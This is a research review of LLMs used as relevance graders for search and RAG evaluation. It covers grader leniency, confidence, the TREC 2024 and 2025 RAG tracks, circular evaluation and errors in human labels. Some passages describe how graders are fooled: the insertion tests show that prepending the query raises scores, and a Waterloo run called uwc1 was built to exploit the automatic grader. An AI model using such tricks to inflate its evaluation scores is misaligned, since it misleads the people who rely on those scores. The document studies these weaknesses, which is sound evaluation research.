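Most systems scored higher with the models' labels than with human ones, but their order changed little. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.78 and 0.94. Most models' labels narrowed the gaps between systems, much as the error formula in the previous section predicts, and hid real improvements more often than they showed false ones. GPT-4o's labels, by contrast, exaggerated the differences between systems and seldom hid a real one.

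The models' labels raised the scores of word-matching systems, such as BM25, nearly twice as much as those of neural systems. Much of this difference arose because the word-matching systems were weaker, and lenient grading raises weak systems' scores most. When the researchers compared 13 word-matching systems with five neural ones of similar quality, the gap was smaller but remained for every model except GPT-4o, whose labels favoured the neural systems. Five neural systems are too few to settle the matter, but a team comparing BM25 with a dense retriever still has reason to measure the grader's error separately on each.

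### Inserting an answer, the words or the question

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, ran similar tests on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. The passages came from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tracks, and the prompts were variations on UMBRELA, a widely used grading prompt whose leniency the next section examines.

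When the models gave yes-or-no verdicts, they rated 19 to 45% of all passages too high and 2 to 11% too low. On the four-point scale, they rated 45 to 67% too high and 5 to 12% too low. The four-point figures are higher partly because they include passages raised from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3, which wouldn't change a hit rate. The 19 to 45% range understates the false-positive rate, because its denominator includes the relevant passages, which a yes-or-no grader can't overrate.

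The researchers then put one sentence at the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had scored as irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

- **Meaning only.** The sentence answers the query without using its words, by explaining that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives.
- **Words only.** The sentence mentions the terms "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping in text data.
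- **Query only.** The sentence is the query itself.

Only the first version adds an answer, and most models gave those passages a 1 or 2, rarely a 3. A 2 is reasonable, since the TREC scale uses it for answers hidden among other material, but a 1 means the model missed the answer. The query words alone also raised some scores. Gemma scored these passages about as high as the ones with a real answer, while Qwen mostly gave them a 0. The query alone had the strongest effect, and Gemma gave a 3 to most passages containing it. Mistral and Qwen were much less affected.

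The same grader can therefore reject a passage that answers the question in different words and accept one that repeats the question without answering it. The second error could be especially common on pages that print a question as a heading, such as forums and FAQs.

Passage length also affected the graders' scores. When another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, shortened passages while keeping their meaning, scores fell. When it lengthened them, low-rated passages scored higher, though some highly rated ones lost points. A team that switches to longer passages could therefore see measured recall rise even if the retriever has not improved. Changing sentences between active and passive voice made little difference to the scores.

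### Confidence is a poor filter

Graders were about as confident in their false positives as in their true positives, so a team cannot count on catching the errors by sending only low-confidence verdicts to people. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that each model assigned to the label it chose. When four-point grades were reduced to relevant or not relevant, Qwen's average confidence on the 2019 passages was 0.977 for true positives and 0.976 for false positives. Gemma's was slightly higher for false positives. Llama had the largest gap, on the 2020 passages, with 0.908 for true positives and 0.870 for false positives. With yes-or-no verdicts, every model averaged over 0.95 whether it was right or wrong.

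A rule such as "accept anything above 0.9" would accept most of these false positives. The least confident verdicts could still contain some useful signal even with averages this close, and larger models may behave differently.

Repeating the question in another form was more informative. The researchers showed each model two passages of different quality, asked which was better, then swapped the order and asked again. The model changed its choice in 24 to 45% of pairs, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was more than 95% confident both times. When the choice stayed the same, it was right 85 to 93% of the time. This test used pairs, so a team would need to check whether consistency is equally informative for verdicts on single passages.

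### Stricter models

Not every grader is lenient. In *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026), three models judged whole Wikipedia articles for 120 queries from INEX, an earlier search-evaluation project. An article counted as relevant if INEX assessors had highlighted any relevant text in it. The irrelevant articles came from three bands in a ranking that merged the results of many search systems.

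| INEX 2009 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles accepted | 90% | 61% | 57% |
| Irrelevant articles accepted, ranks 1–100 | 70% | 22% | 19% |
| Irrelevant articles accepted, ranks 400–500 | 58% | 14% | 13% |
| Irrelevant articles accepted, ranks 700–800 | 52% | 12% | 10% |

All three models accepted fewer irrelevant articles further down the ranking, where articles have less in common with the query. The false-positive rates of the two OpenAI models roughly halved between the first band and the last. A false-positive rate measured on randomly chosen irrelevant documents will therefore underestimate the rate on the irrelevant documents a good retriever returns.

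The small Llama model accepted nearly everything, while the OpenAI models rejected about 40% of the relevant articles. With the rates for the top band, the threshold formula from the previous section gives 88% for Llama, which means it would overstate the share of relevant articles whenever the true share was below that. GPT-4o-mini would overstate the share only if the true share was below 31%, and would understate it above that.

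Saha and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more conservative. Their evidence is mainly the contrast between Llama and the other two models. They treat GPT-4o-mini as the most advanced of the three, but GPT-4.1-mini is newer, and the two behaved much alike. Some of the apparent strictness may come from the length of the articles, the longest relevant one being about 160,000 characters. In a separate test, the models had trouble picking out a small relevant portion of a long text, a difficulty that a grader reading 100-word passages doesn't have.

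*NormasTCU* (2026), which tested models on a Brazilian Portuguese collection, found the opposite tendency, with every model using the label "irrelevant" less often than any human annotator did. A team can't assume from a model's size or reputation which way it will err.

Saha and colleagues also question the role of shared words. Among the irrelevant articles in the top band, they compared Llama's estimated probability of relevance with each article's BM25 score for the query. The rank correlation was only 0.26 for the 2009 queries and 0.28 for 2010. They take this as contrary to Alaofi's findings, but both results can hold, because articles that reach the top 100 already share many words with the query, which leaves less variation to correlate with. The insertion tests are better evidence of cause because they changed the words and left the rest of the passage alone. The weak correlation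 still suggests that other things account for many of Llama's false positives.

### Six kinds of false positive

The examples below all use the question "In which year did Marie Curie's elder daughter win a Nobel Prize?" The answer is 1935. In each example, a grader accepts a passage that does not establish that answer.

| Kind | Passage |
|---|---|
| Shared words | A quiz page prints the question without the answer. |
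| Right topic, no answer | A biography describes how Curie's two daughters grew up. |
| Part of the evidence | A family history names Irène as the elder daughter but doesn't mention her prize. |
| Wrong entity or date | An encyclopedia entry gives 1911 as the year Curie herself won the chemistry prize. |
| Unwarranted inference | An article dates Irène's prize-winning discovery to 1934, and the grader takes this as the year of the prize. |
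| Gap filled from the model's own knowledge | A list of winners gives 1935 for Irène Joliot-Curie but doesn't say whose daughter she was. |

**Shared words** have the strongest support, because two research groups produced the error by adding words and changing nothing else.

There is good but less direct evidence that graders accept **passages on the right topic** even when they don't answer the query. Graders wrongly accept more documents near the top of a ranking, but those documents match the query in wording as well as topic. Saha and colleagues also asked models to extract the relevant text from relevant articles. Human assessors had highlighted only 53 to 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini extracted, depending on the examples in the prompt. The model treated much of the nearby text as useful when the assessors had not.

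The paired cases of Chen, Hua and Xiao, described earlier, support **partial evidence** as an explanation. In some pairs, one version lacks a passage that the answer depends on. GPT-6 Luna often gave both versions of a pair the same verdict, although this includes pairs in which it rejected both.

**A wrong entity or date** is easy to define, but there is less evidence about it from graders specifically. *MisleadQA* (2026) checks for it separately, using a prompt that has the model judge only whether a passage concerns the same entity, time and place as the question, ignoring whether the answer is correct. A team could run such a check before asking whether the passage is sufficient to answer the question.

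In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four large models to compare summaries with their source texts and list every claim that the source did not support. The models missed errors such as altered details and true facts joined in the wrong way. One example was an adjective moved from a space mission to the research that followed it, which is similar to attaching Curie's date to her daughter.

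**Unwarranted inference** has the least support of the six, and none of these experiments isolates it. Graders probably make both this mistake and the opposite one. In the summary test, many of the errors were claims that a model flagged as unsupported although they followed from the text.

Two experiments on related tasks support the explanation that **models fill gaps from their own knowledge**. Among the errors that all four models missed in the summary test, the most common was a detail that was true but absent from the source. For example, if a summary placed a protest in London and the source named no city, a model that already knew the location might not notice. To test this explanation, annotators replaced such details with similar but false ones, such as another British city. The models then caught 88.1% of the false details. The source supported neither version, so the models seem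 to have missed the original details because they were true.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that compare an answer with a supplied reference answer. The experiments replaced the reference with a wrong one and told the grader to follow it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. When the replacement agreed with what the grader had learned in training, accuracy hardly changed. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

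*Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also tended to rely on its own knowledge when it disagreed with human annotators. The paper warns that newer models could be worse, but GPT-5's small losses are evidence against that for this type of grading.

Neither experiment measures how often a sufficiency grader fills in a missing fact from its own knowledge. The rate is probably higher for famous facts than for facts in a company's private documents, which the model has never seen. These errors may do users little harm, since the model that writes the answer may know the missing fact too, but they still credit the retriever with evidence the retriever didn't find.

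Private documents won't remove the other kinds of error. GPT-6 Luna did poorly on the invented news stories described earlier, and memory can't explain its errors there.

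## Assessors against an LLM grader at TREC

In 2024 TREC, the series of search tests that supplied many of the passages in the previous section, had human assessors and an LLM grader label the same search results. The grader marked about 31% more passages relevant than the assessors did, but the competing search systems ranked in nearly the same order under both sets of labels. Researchers still disagree about whether such a grader can replace assessors. Much of the dispute is about the difference between ranking systems correctly and measuring how good each one is.

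### How TREC builds an answer key

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement standards agency, has run TREC since 1991. Each year's tests are grouped into tracks, which cover different search problems. Research teams receive a collection of documents and a set of topics, each describing what a searcher wants to know. They send back runs, the ranked lists their systems produce.

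Nobody can read every document in the collection for every topic, so TREC uses pooling. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the method. For each topic, NIST merges the top documents from the runs into one list without duplicates. If the top two documents are A and B in one run, B and C in another, and B and D in a third, the pool is A, B, C and D. The person who wrote the topic reads the pool and decides which documents are relevant. Anything outside the pool counts as not relevant, so document recall at TREC is the share of the pool's relevant documents that a run returned.

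This work takes about six trained contractors two to four weeks for a typical track. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a large campaign in the tens of thousands of dollars, which explains much of the interest in automatic grading.

A second assessor would disagree with some of the labels. Soboroff cites a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees, which found that such disagreements do not affect the order of the systems. Researchers therefore usually test a new labelling method by checking whether it reproduces the official order, as the organisers of the 2024 comparison did.

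### The 2024 comparison

The 2024 RAG Track gave teams 301 queries to run over a large collection of web passages, returning up to 100 passages per query. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs. The grader was UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of the relevance grader Microsoft built for Bing. UMBRELA used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a prompt containing the query, the passage and the 0-to-3 scale described in the previous section. The model assesses the searcher's probable intent, how well the passage matches it and how trustworthy the passage is, then gives a grade.

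The organisers compared four ways of labelling the pools. The label file on TREC's *2024 RAG Search Track* page records which one applied to each human judgment.

- Assessors graded the whole pool without help, as in earlier years.
- UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, and assessors graded the rest.
- UMBRELA removed the same passages, and assessors saw its grade for each remaining passage before giving their own.
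- UMBRELA graded everything.

Assessors graded 27 topics without help. The table shows the average number of passages per topic that the assessors and UMBRELA gave each grade on these topics.

| Grade | Assessors | UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 172 | 108 |
| 1 | 73 | 115 |
| 2 | 57 | 77 |
| 3 | 27 | 33 |
| 2 or 3 (relevant) | 84 | 110 |

The number of relevant passages rose 31%, from 84 to 110. The increase would be 43% (from 157 to 225) if grade 1 also counted as relevant, and 22% if only grade 3 did. The largest shift was from grade 0 to grade 1, much as in the experiments that inserted query words into irrelevant passages.

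If we treat the assessors' labels as correct, these totals also set limits on UMBRELA's error rates. UMBRELA accepted 110 passages and the assessors accepted 84, so at least 26 of UMBRELA's were false positives. Its grader precision was therefore at most about 76%, and its false-positive rate was at least about 11% (26 of the 245 passages that the assessors rejected). These limits are approximate because the two columns add up to slightly different totals.

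The organisers concluded that the assessors applied stricter criteria than UMBRELA. They found cases where the model drew inferences that people would consider unwarranted, and fewer cases of the reverse. This is some evidence that unwarranted inferences are a cause of false positives, whereas the earlier experiments offered little.

Their main result concerned the order of the systems, which they compared on three measures. Two were versions of nDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. It adds up the grades of the passages in a list, gives less weight to lower positions, and divides by the score of the best possible list:

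nDCG@k = (discounted sum of grades in the first k places) ÷ (the same sum for an ideal ordering)

The organisers scored the systems on nDCG@20, nDCG@100 and Recall@100 (document recall over the first 100 passages). The order of the systems under UMBRELA's labels correlated highly with the order under the assessors' labels on all three measures. The organisers concluded that automatic labels can replace fully manual ones for measuring how well whole runs perform. They also found that having people correct or complete UMBRELA's work did not bring the order any closer to the fully manual one, so the extra human work had no obvious benefit.

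This result does not depend on GPT-4o. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, performs very similarly to GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse, and smaller models did worse still.

### The right order with the wrong level

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ (all pairs)

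The organisers reported a tau of 0.89, which means that about 5.5% of system pairs swapped order. Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if every system's score rose by 20 points.

The any-passage rule from the section on Google's grader shows how large the error can be while the order stays perfect. With ten passages per question and a 7.5% false-positive rate per passage, that grader counted 97% of true hits and 54% of true misses as hits. Here are the hit rates it would report for four invented retrievers:

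| Retriever | True hit rate | Reported hit rate | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 73% | 28 points |
| B | 55% | 78% | 23 points |
| C | 65% | 82% | 17 points |
| D | 75% | 86% | 11 points |

Tau is 1 because all six pairs are in the right order. A team could use these figures to choose D over C. But if the same grader reported 85% for a fifth retriever, its true hit rate would be only about 72%. Evidence that the grader ranks systems well therefore supports using it to choose between retrievers, but doesn't support a claim that recall is 85%.

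Leniency is harder to see in TREC's measures, nDCG and document recall, because the grader's labels affect the denominator as well as the numerator. Suppose a run returns 42 of the 84 passages that the assessors marked relevant, and 55 of the 110 that UMBRELA marked relevant. Its document recall is 50% with either set of labels, although UMBRELA accepted 13 more of its passages. The hit rate's denominator is the number of questions, which the labels don't change, so nothing offsets the extra acceptances.

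The 2024 data also can't show how much UMBRELA would inflate a hit rate, because topics average 84 relevant passages and almost any working retriever would find at least one. A company's question about its own refund policy might have only one sufficient passage, so a false positive can turn a miss into a hit.

Whether an LLM grader ranks search systems reliably can depend on the measure. On its Brazilian Portuguese collection, *NormasTCU* found that an LLM grader was adequate for comparing systems by nDCG@10 or by mean reciprocal rank, which depends on the position of the first relevant document, but not by precision or recall over the first ten documents. The paper connects this to specialised fields, where relevant documents are often scarce.

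### Disagreement among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, rejected the organisers' conclusion. They argue, among other points, that weak systems inflate tau. Any grader can tell a poor run from an excellent one, so a competition with many poor runs contains many easy pairs, but researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

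Clarke and Dietz recalculated tau for the runs that ranked highest under the assessors' labels. Tau was about 0.85 for the top 60 of 75 runs, with 8% of pairs swapped, but fell to 0.51 for the top 20, with 24% swapped. The run ranked first under UMBRELA was fifth under the assessors' labels, and the run ranked first under those labels was sixth under UMBRELA.

Some of this drop has nothing to do with the grader. The best systems have similar scores and there were only 27 topics, so small differences in the labels can change the order. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that chance may explain some of the differences. The comparison also had only one panel of assessors, so it can't show how much the order would change if a second panel judged the same topics. The figures are therefore good evidence that UMBRELA's order is unreliable near the top, but weaker evidence that it is less reliable than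 a second panel's would be.

Researchers at SIGIR 2025, a search conference, also found that LLM labels ranked the best systems poorly. When they tested whether the differences between systems were larger than chance would explain, many differences were significant with LLM labels but not with human labels. Alaofi and colleagues, however, found that most models' labels hid real differences more often than they showed false ones. The direction of the error seems to vary with the grader and the collection, so a team can't rely on a significance test to catch it.

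### When the retriever and the grader share mistakes

Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had also entered a run, called uwc1, designed to exploit automatic grading. The team merged the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them, then compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. The team ordered the passages first by those comparisons, then by grade, and then by the preliminary rankings. The run came 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the assessors.

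The team used the same model as UMBRELA but an older published prompt, which suggests that two graders can share many mistakes without being identical.

A system may use an LLM to choose its passages without trying to cheat. Many search systems have a re-ranker, a second model that reorders the passages a retriever has found, and LLMs do this well. Another Waterloo run, uwc2, used an LLM grader to re-rank the track's baseline list. Re-ranking moved the list from 9th to 4th place under the assessors and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA. The improvement was real, and UMBRELA did not exaggerate the change in rank.

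An LLM grader that produces few false hits on five passages can still inflate recall badly if it also helped to choose them. Suppose a system retrieves 100 candidates, has an LLM grade them all, and returns the best five. If none of the 100 contains the answer, any passages the LLM accepts by mistake go to the top of the list, and the same LLM accepts them again when it grades the search. The chance of counting this miss as a hit therefore depends on all 100 candidates, although the user sees only five. With a false-positive rate of 1% per passage, the any-passage formula gives about 63% for 100 candidates, compared with about 5% for five passages chosen without the grader. The 63% assumes that the grader repeats its mistakes exactly, and clustered errors or easier passages would lower it.

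Clarke and Dietz simulated an extreme case with the track's real data. They re-ranked every submitted run using UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new runs with both UMBRELA's labels and the assessors'. Re-ranking consistently improved the runs under the assessors' labels. But the two sets of labels now agreed much less about which system was best:

| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, after re-ranking with UMBRELA |
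|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

A tau of −0.40 among five systems means that seven of the ten pairs were ranked in opposite order. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95, close to perfect, under UMBRELA, but 0.68 to 0.72 under the assessors' labels.

Researchers call this circular evaluation. The simulation used the same labels for re-ranking and scoring, so it shows the effect at its strongest. The effect should be smaller, but probably not absent, when the re-ranker and grader are different models. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) turned re-rankers into graders and used them to score re-rankers. Each grader ranked the re-ranker it was made from first, followed by others from the same model family and then the rest.

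The bias does not always favour systems built on language models. The graders in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* often rated BM25 higher than UMBRELA did. Most of the graders that Alaofi and colleagues tested also favoured word-matching systems. But the runs in that study date from 2021 and 2022, before LLM re-rankers were common, so they provide little evidence about systems that share a grader's mistakes.

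Circularity can also arise when the scores used to check a grader come from another LLM. RAGTIME, another TREC track, took its official scores for 2025 from an LLM grader built on Llama 3.3. Farzi and colleagues tested two other models against one of these scores, a combined measure of content and citations. Llama 3.1 reached a tau of 0.54 and Qwen2.5 reached 0.47. On the RAG Track, where human assessors did the scoring, Qwen2.5 did slightly better than Llama 3.1. The differences are small, but they are consistent with models from the same family making similar mistakes.

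### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff, who works at NIST, objects more generally that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because both consist of predicting which documents are relevant. If a model made those predictions well enough to serve as the answer key, a team could use it as the search system. When a model's output is the key, a system's score measures how closely it resembles that model.

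Soboroff adds a short proof that no system can score higher than its answer key. A system gets a perfect score by ranking every document marked relevant in the key above all the others. Suppose A and B are marked relevant, but the truly relevant documents are A and C. A system that returns A and C has made no mistakes, yet only one of its two documents counts. He predicts that when a better model comes out, systems built on it will look worse than systems built on the old one, because their results will differ from the old model's labels.

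A lenient grader can overstate the quality of a retriever that shares its mistakes and understate the quality of one that avoids them, so the better retriever may score lower.

Soboroff says that human labels impose a ceiling too. Assessors make mistakes, and a second assessor scored against the first would not get a perfect score. He accepts this ceiling because search systems exist to serve people, so human judgment is the ideal to aim for.

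Part of the argument applies only to a fixed answer key, which gives a system no credit for finding a relevant document outside the pool. An LLM grader avoids this problem if it judges whatever the retriever returns, but the ceiling still applies to passages it judges wrongly.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already raised the worry about circularity and offered two replies. The first is that the grader may be too expensive to run over a whole collection, so nobody could use it as the search system. The second is that it may have information the retriever lacks. The paper notes that the first reply fails if a team uses the grader to re-rank a few documents, as the Waterloo team did a year later.

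The second reply is stronger, and Soboroff largely accepts it. He agrees that a model trained on human judgments for the same topics, for example, could produce a useful answer key. In question answering, a reference answer can help in a similar way, because it gives the grader information that the retriever lacks.

Rahmani, Siro and colleagues also defend automatic grading. In *Judging the Judges*, they argue that it could let researchers build test collections with a fraction of the labour, including on new topics and in settings where annotators are hard to find. Soboroff quotes Microsoft researchers who found LLM labels for Bing more accurate than those of any third-party labeller. He replies that Bing used crowd labels at a low level of a hierarchy, with more careful judgments above them. He thinks LLM labels may be good enough for that role, or as rough training data, but not as the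 final standard.

*NormasTCU* favours several expert annotators, but suggests that if a team can afford only one, LLM labels may give a stable baseline for ranking systems by nDCG@10 or mean reciprocal rank. One annotator's labels are also an imperfect standard, because annotators' judgements vary.

### The 2025 track

The next RAG Track replaced short queries with narratives, which are requests of two or three sentences covering several questions. One narrative covers both the effect of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and changes in equipment and training. The organisers split each narrative into sub-narratives, such as "Athlete compensation issues", as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. GPT-4.1 models drafted the sub-narratives, and people then checked and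 edited them.

Assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 by counting the sub-narratives covered:

- 0: the passage is unrelated to the narrative.
- 1: it offers only general information.
- 2: it addresses one sub-narrative.
- 3: it covers two or three.
- 4: it covers four or more.

A passage can earn a grade of 4 on this scale without being sufficient for the whole request. The sports narrative has nine sub-narratives, and a passage that omits five of them can still earn a 4.

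The organisers produced the automatic grades by combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Qwen3 model and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. The prompt was stricter than a plain relevance question, with instructions not to count a sub-narrative that a passage only mentioned and to lower the grade if the passage contained unrelated material.

Assessors had time to judge 22 of the 105 narratives. Upadhyay and colleagues report that automatic and manual scores agreed well for whole runs, but less consistently on individual narratives. In 45 of the 46 retrieval runs, nDCG@30 was slightly lower under the automatic labels, so the automatic scores were not generally inflated.

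The track also tested whether cited passages supported the sentences in generated answers. The organisers compared GPT-OSS 120B with assessors on 17 narratives, and the model gave higher scores. The scores are for weighted recall, the share of an answer's sentences that the cited passage supports, with partial support counting as half. The table below shows a few of the scores from both tests.

| Measure and run | Assessors | LLM grader |
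|---|---|---|
| nDCG@30, best retrieval run | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| nDCG@30, BM25 baseline | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Recall@100, best retrieval run | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Recall@100, BM25 baseline | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Citation support, highest-scoring run | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Citation support, a run using GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

GPT-OSS 120B gave higher citation scores than the assessors did to every run that both scored, mostly by 5 to 20 percentage points. Upadhyay and colleagues call the model a reliable substitute for manual evaluation at the level of whole runs. That fairly describes how it ranked the runs, but its scores overstate the share of supported sentences.

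The contrast with the retrieval scores fits the earlier point about denominators. Citation support resembles a hit rate, because the number of sentences is fixed and each extra acceptance raises the score. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, since the two tasks used different models and prompts. Some of the disagreement may also come from assessors' mistakes, which were examined in a study of citation support at TREC 2024 that the next section covers.

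### What an agreement of 0.34 means

In 2025 the track also had a relevance-judgment task, in which teams submitted labels instead of search results. Five groups submitted 36 runs, and the best reached an "agreement fraction" of 0.30 to 0.34 with the assessors. This fraction seems to measure something other than the share of labels a grader got right.

Upadhyay and colleagues describe the fraction as pairwise agreement, with ties and disagreements counted separately. That suggests it compares two passages at a time. The assessor and the grader agree if they grade the same passage higher and disagree if they grade different passages higher, and equal grades make a tie. The fraction also appears for runs whose labels were not on the 0–4 scale, which would make sense if it compares order but not if it counts identical labels.

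On that reading, ties keep the fraction well below 1. If assessors gave grades in the same proportions as in 2024, they would give both items the same grade in about 36% of pairs, so a perfect grader would reach only 0.64. A grader that assigned the same mix of grades at random would reach about 0.21. The best score of 0.34 would then be better than chance but far from perfect. The 2025 proportions were probably different, so these limits are only a guide.

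GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, with the list of sub-narratives in its prompt and reasoning set to medium. Other runs between 0.30 and 0.34 used the 120B or 20B version of GPT-OSS, or came from the HLTCOE group. Among the organisers' other entries, a GPT-5 run and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 0.29, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.18 to 0.21, depending on the prompt.

The organisers also calculated Cohen's kappa for runs that used the 0–4 scale, and the highest was 0.21, again from GPT-OSS 120B. The two measures ranked some runs differently. One HLTCOE run had an agreement fraction of 0.32 but a kappa of 0.01, while a GPT-4.1 run had an agreement fraction of 0.21 and a kappa of 0.19. Kappa on a five-point scale is a demanding test if it treats a 3 in place of a 4 as a full disagreement, so the 0.21 doesn't apply to yes-or-no verdicts. Neither measure shows whether the graders were too lenient.

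Assessors and an LLM grader can agree poorly on single passages but well on whole runs, because random errors average out over many passages and topics. Errors in a consistent direction do not average out, so a team that reports only an average hit rate has to measure them, though it can tolerate random errors.

Farzi and colleagues used the 2025 data to test graders on complete answers. They ranked systems by the graders' results and compared this ranking with the RAG Track's official one, which depends on how many essential facts each answer contains. With UMBRELA's prompt, tau was 0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5 72B. A version of tau that gives more weight to the best systems was only 0.21 for Llama and 0.33 for Qwen. Both models date from 2024, and UMBRELA's designers wrote the prompt for passages, so newer models with a prompt suited to complete answers may do better.

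They also tried a simple scorer that combines word matching with answer length and uses no language model. Its tau was 0.26 on the RAG Track. On DRAGUN, a track about judging the credibility of news articles, its tau was 0.53, higher than the 0.40 and 0.43 of the two language models, which used a different prompt. A grader that works on one task therefore needs to be checked again on the next.

TREC has since created a separate track, Auto-Judge, to compare graders. It took submissions until 30 September 2026, before the assessors' labels were available, so nobody could tune a grader to match them. The organisers planned to score the entries against those labels after the TREC 2026 conference.

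## When the human label is the mistake

Most of the error rates given so far count a grader's verdict as wrong whenever a person disagreed with it. But people mislabel passages too, so some apparent false positives are correct. When researchers have had disputed cases read again, the new reader has often agreed with the model. However, they usually recheck only the disputed cases, which favours the model.

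### Ninety-four passages from TREC 2019

*Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (Benescu and de Jong, 2026) makes the boldest claim against human labels. It uses the 9,260 query-passage pairs in the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, which human assessors graded on the 0-to-3 scale described earlier. The assessors' average grade was 0.79. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 graded the same pairs twice, averaging 1.03 without step-by-step reasoning and 1.23 with it.

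With reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave a 3 to 94 passages that the assessors had given a 0, about twice as many as without reasoning. Benescu and de Jong conclude that the assessors were wrong about 89 of them (95%) and that only five were real false positives. Two of the five describe lipopolysaccharides, molecules found in bacteria. GPT-5.1 accepted them for the query "lps laws definition" because lipopolysaccharides are also abbreviated LPS.

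Some of the assessors' mistakes are obvious. One query asks for the difference between an RN (an American nursing licence) and a BSN (a nursing degree). The passage explains that graduates have the BSN but must pass state exams to become an RN. The assessor labelled it 0, which can't be right, because a 0 means that a passage has nothing to do with the query.

Other examples are less convincing. For "example of monotonic function", the passage describes a proportion that grew "steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next. That may deserve more than a 0, but TREC reserves a 3 for passages dedicated to the query. For a query about the life cycle of a flea, the quoted text describes adults that live 7 to 10 days and lay eggs in moist soil. Fleas lay eggs on their hosts, and the description fits fungus gnats better, so the assessor may well have been right.

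Several passages answer the query without naming its subject. One begins "It is located near Roissy" and gives a distance of 25 km from Paris, which answers whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in the city only if "it" means the airport. This passage would probably fail Google's definition of sufficiency, under which a reader can't assume that Ali's Paris is in France. Whether the assessor made a mistake therefore depends partly on which definition is used.

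The re-reading was also informal. The paper mentions no separate annotators, second reader or blinding, so the two authors apparently did it themselves. They knew both verdicts on each passage, because they had used those verdicts to choose the passages, and they were arguing that people and search systems overlook relevant text that doesn't resemble the query. They accept that their results suggest, but do not prove, that models can outperform human annotators, and they propose that trained annotators compare the two sets of labels.

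Even if all 89 labels were wrong, they would make up about 1% of the dataset. The 94 passages are also the most extreme disagreements. Benescu and de Jong did not re-read the passages that an assessor scored 1 and GPT-5.1 scored 2, although these also count as false positives on a yes-or-no scale, so the 95% can't be generalized to all of GPT-5.1's false positives.

In the paper, a neural retriever gave the 94 passages an average similarity to their queries of 0.44, against 0.50 for the true positives. This is a clue to the cause, because an assessor who skims for the query's words could easily miss a less similar passage. That mistake is the reverse of the query-word error, in which a grader accepts a passage because it repeats the query.

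*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) examines similar disagreements and attributes them to the model. Its grader differed from the human label by at least two grades on 1,009 of 4,412 pairs, and was too lenient in 92.2% of those cases. The passages that people graded 0 and the model graded 2 tended to be on topic but omit important details of the query.

### Independent readers at TREC

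TREC's 2024 RAG track provides better evidence, because a new reader labelled the disputed cases from scratch. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers answers from 45 systems on 36 topics. GPT-4o and NIST's assessors judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all. On 22 of the topics, the assessors did not see GPT-4o's labels. The table breaks down the 6,742 pairs of labels.

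| | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: no support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Assessor: full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

The two agreed on 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o gave the higher label in 31% and the lower one in 13%.

An independent human reader then relabelled 537 disagreements, about 15 from each topic. On the 22 topics, this reader agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the assessor 31%, and with neither 18%. If the same shares held for all the disagreements on those topics, the reader would find about 22 errors by GPT-4o and 30 by the assessors in every 100 pairs, not counting pairs where both gave the same wrong label. The assessors' labels were therefore a poor standard for these disagreements, but GPT-4o was also wrong about half the time. These results rest on one person's judgment.

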